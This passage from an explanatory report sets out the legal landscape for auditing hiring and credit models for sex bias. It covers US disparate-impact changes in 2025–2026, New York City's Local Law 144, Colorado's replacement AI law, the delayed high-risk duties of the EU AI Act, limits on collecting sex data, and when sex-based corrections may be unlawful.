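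The Uniform Guidelines partly allow for this. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. An auditor should therefore report the ratio with its confidence interval.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If an employer accepts 98% of men and 90% of women, it rejects women five times as often as men, but the impact ratio for acceptances is 0.92.

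### US federal changes in 2025 and 2026

An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the agency's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argues that liability based on effects alone pressures employers to make decisions by race. In its view, a disparate impact should lead to liability only when it reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The office would also presume that selection procedures are job-related, require claimants to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity,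 and require proof that an alternative is equally effective.

Under this reading, the company with the hiring model could argue that career breaks are plausibly relevant to the job, even though the work-sample results suggest otherwise. It could still lose at the third step, because a version of the model with less impact was at least as accurate.

The opinion guides the executive branch but cannot overrule the courts or repeal the statute. It mostly concerns race, and its constitutional argument is probably weaker for sex, because courts review government classifications by sex less strictly than those by race. Former agency leaders have criticised it for relying on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

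The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines. The National Law Review (2026) reports a projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own rules. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact without the guidelines, as Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out, but they would lose a familiar standard for showing that a test is valid.

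The change in lending goes further, because on April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) gives July 21 as the rule's effective date, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) describes a federal lawsuit to overturn it.

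It remains unlawful to use sex to set credit terms or to choose a proxy in order to disadvantage women. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, and some state laws also allow such claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore predicts that the rule will have its largest effects on products such as credit cards, personal loans and car loans.

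### New York City and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers must commission an independent bias audit of these tools at least once a year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

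The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, subject to other discrimination laws. It also does not require error rates, flip tests or attribution, so an audit of the hiring model could skip checking how it treats career breaks or qualified applicants. Comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can also miss a gap among top scorers. If an employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, men could dominate that group even if those shares are equal.

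In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city's own review had found one. A statement from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. A missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law or that it doesn't use a tool the law covers, and an outsider often cannot tell which.

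Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it before the main duties took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists what legislators dropped, including the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for impact assessments. Companies still have to make disclosures, and people who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate personal information. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

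### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies many systems for hiring and assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 will require providers of these systems to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The article does not prescribe a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups.

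These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment in July moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new date for systems embedded in products is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight as the reasons. EU non-discrimination law applies in the meantime, so a bank cannot defend a biased model by citing the delay.

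A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a bank that fine-tunes a purchased credit model may have to do the bias checks itself.

### Collecting sex data for the audit

Privacy and discrimination laws may limit the collection of the sex data that an audit needs. The amended AI Act partly addresses this in its new Article 4a, which allows companies to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity and health, to detect and correct bias. The article applies to providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system), and includes systems that aren't high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists conditions: the processing must be strictly necessary, synthetic or anonymised data must be insufficient, and the company must limit reuse, secure the data and delete it after correcting the bias.

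Sex is not a special category under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so an employer that only compares men with women does not need Article 4a. It still needs an ordinary legal basis and may collect only the data it needs. Article 4a becomes relevant when an auditor wants to study women of different ethnic groups or test a diagnosis model on patients' X-rays.

The limit is stricter for US lenders, who generally may not ask for an applicant's sex outside mortgage lending, with a narrow exception for testing their own compliance. They often have to infer sex from first names, which makes the gaps they measure between men and women less reliable. The rule makes it harder for a lender to discriminate directly, but it also makes it harder to detect when a lender's model disadvantages women through a proxy.

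Public data on employment are also shrinking. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end several workforce reports. On December 8, it voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Those reports helped the EEOC decide where to look for discrimination, but they covered employees, not rejected applicants, so they could not have supported a full audit of a hiring model.

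### When a correction may be unlawful

Measuring a gap carries much less legal risk than using each person's sex to close it. In the earlier example of a training programme, adding five points to women's test scores corrected a known error in the test. A US employer that did the same could break the law, because Title VII forbids adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of sex. It is less clear whether every model's output counts as such a test. Separate loan approval thresholds for men and women would conflict with the ban on lenders considering sex.

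Remedies that use sex only during training are easier to defend, since the finished model gives the same output for a man and a woman with the same inputs. They still carry some risk, because the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and a court could apply the same reasoning to sex.

The main precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which arose after New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that before discarding results for such a reason, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court also accepted that an employer may consider how to design a fair test before anyone takes it. By that reasoning, retraining a model before using it is easier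 to defend legally than reversing decisions after seeing who was successful. The company should also record the fault it is correcting, such as biased ratings by managers, because a better-measured outcome is easier to justify than a target share of women.

In June 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on when employers could voluntarily take sex into account to address an actual or potential adverse impact. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defence. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the rescission doesn't reverse the Supreme Court decisions that allowed some voluntary plans. One of these, *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), upheld a plan that considered sex as one factor in a promotion. In lending,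 the new credit rule also restricts special programmes that target customers by sex, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*.

EU law also limits the use of sex, even when it improves predictions. In 2011, the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics. In employment, the Court has let employers prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, if the rule permits exceptions. It has rejected automatic preference and preference for less qualified candidates. The five-point correction is hard to place in either group because it changes how qualification is measured. A company that wanted to use it would need strong evidence that the test understates women's ability, and replacing the test would be safer.
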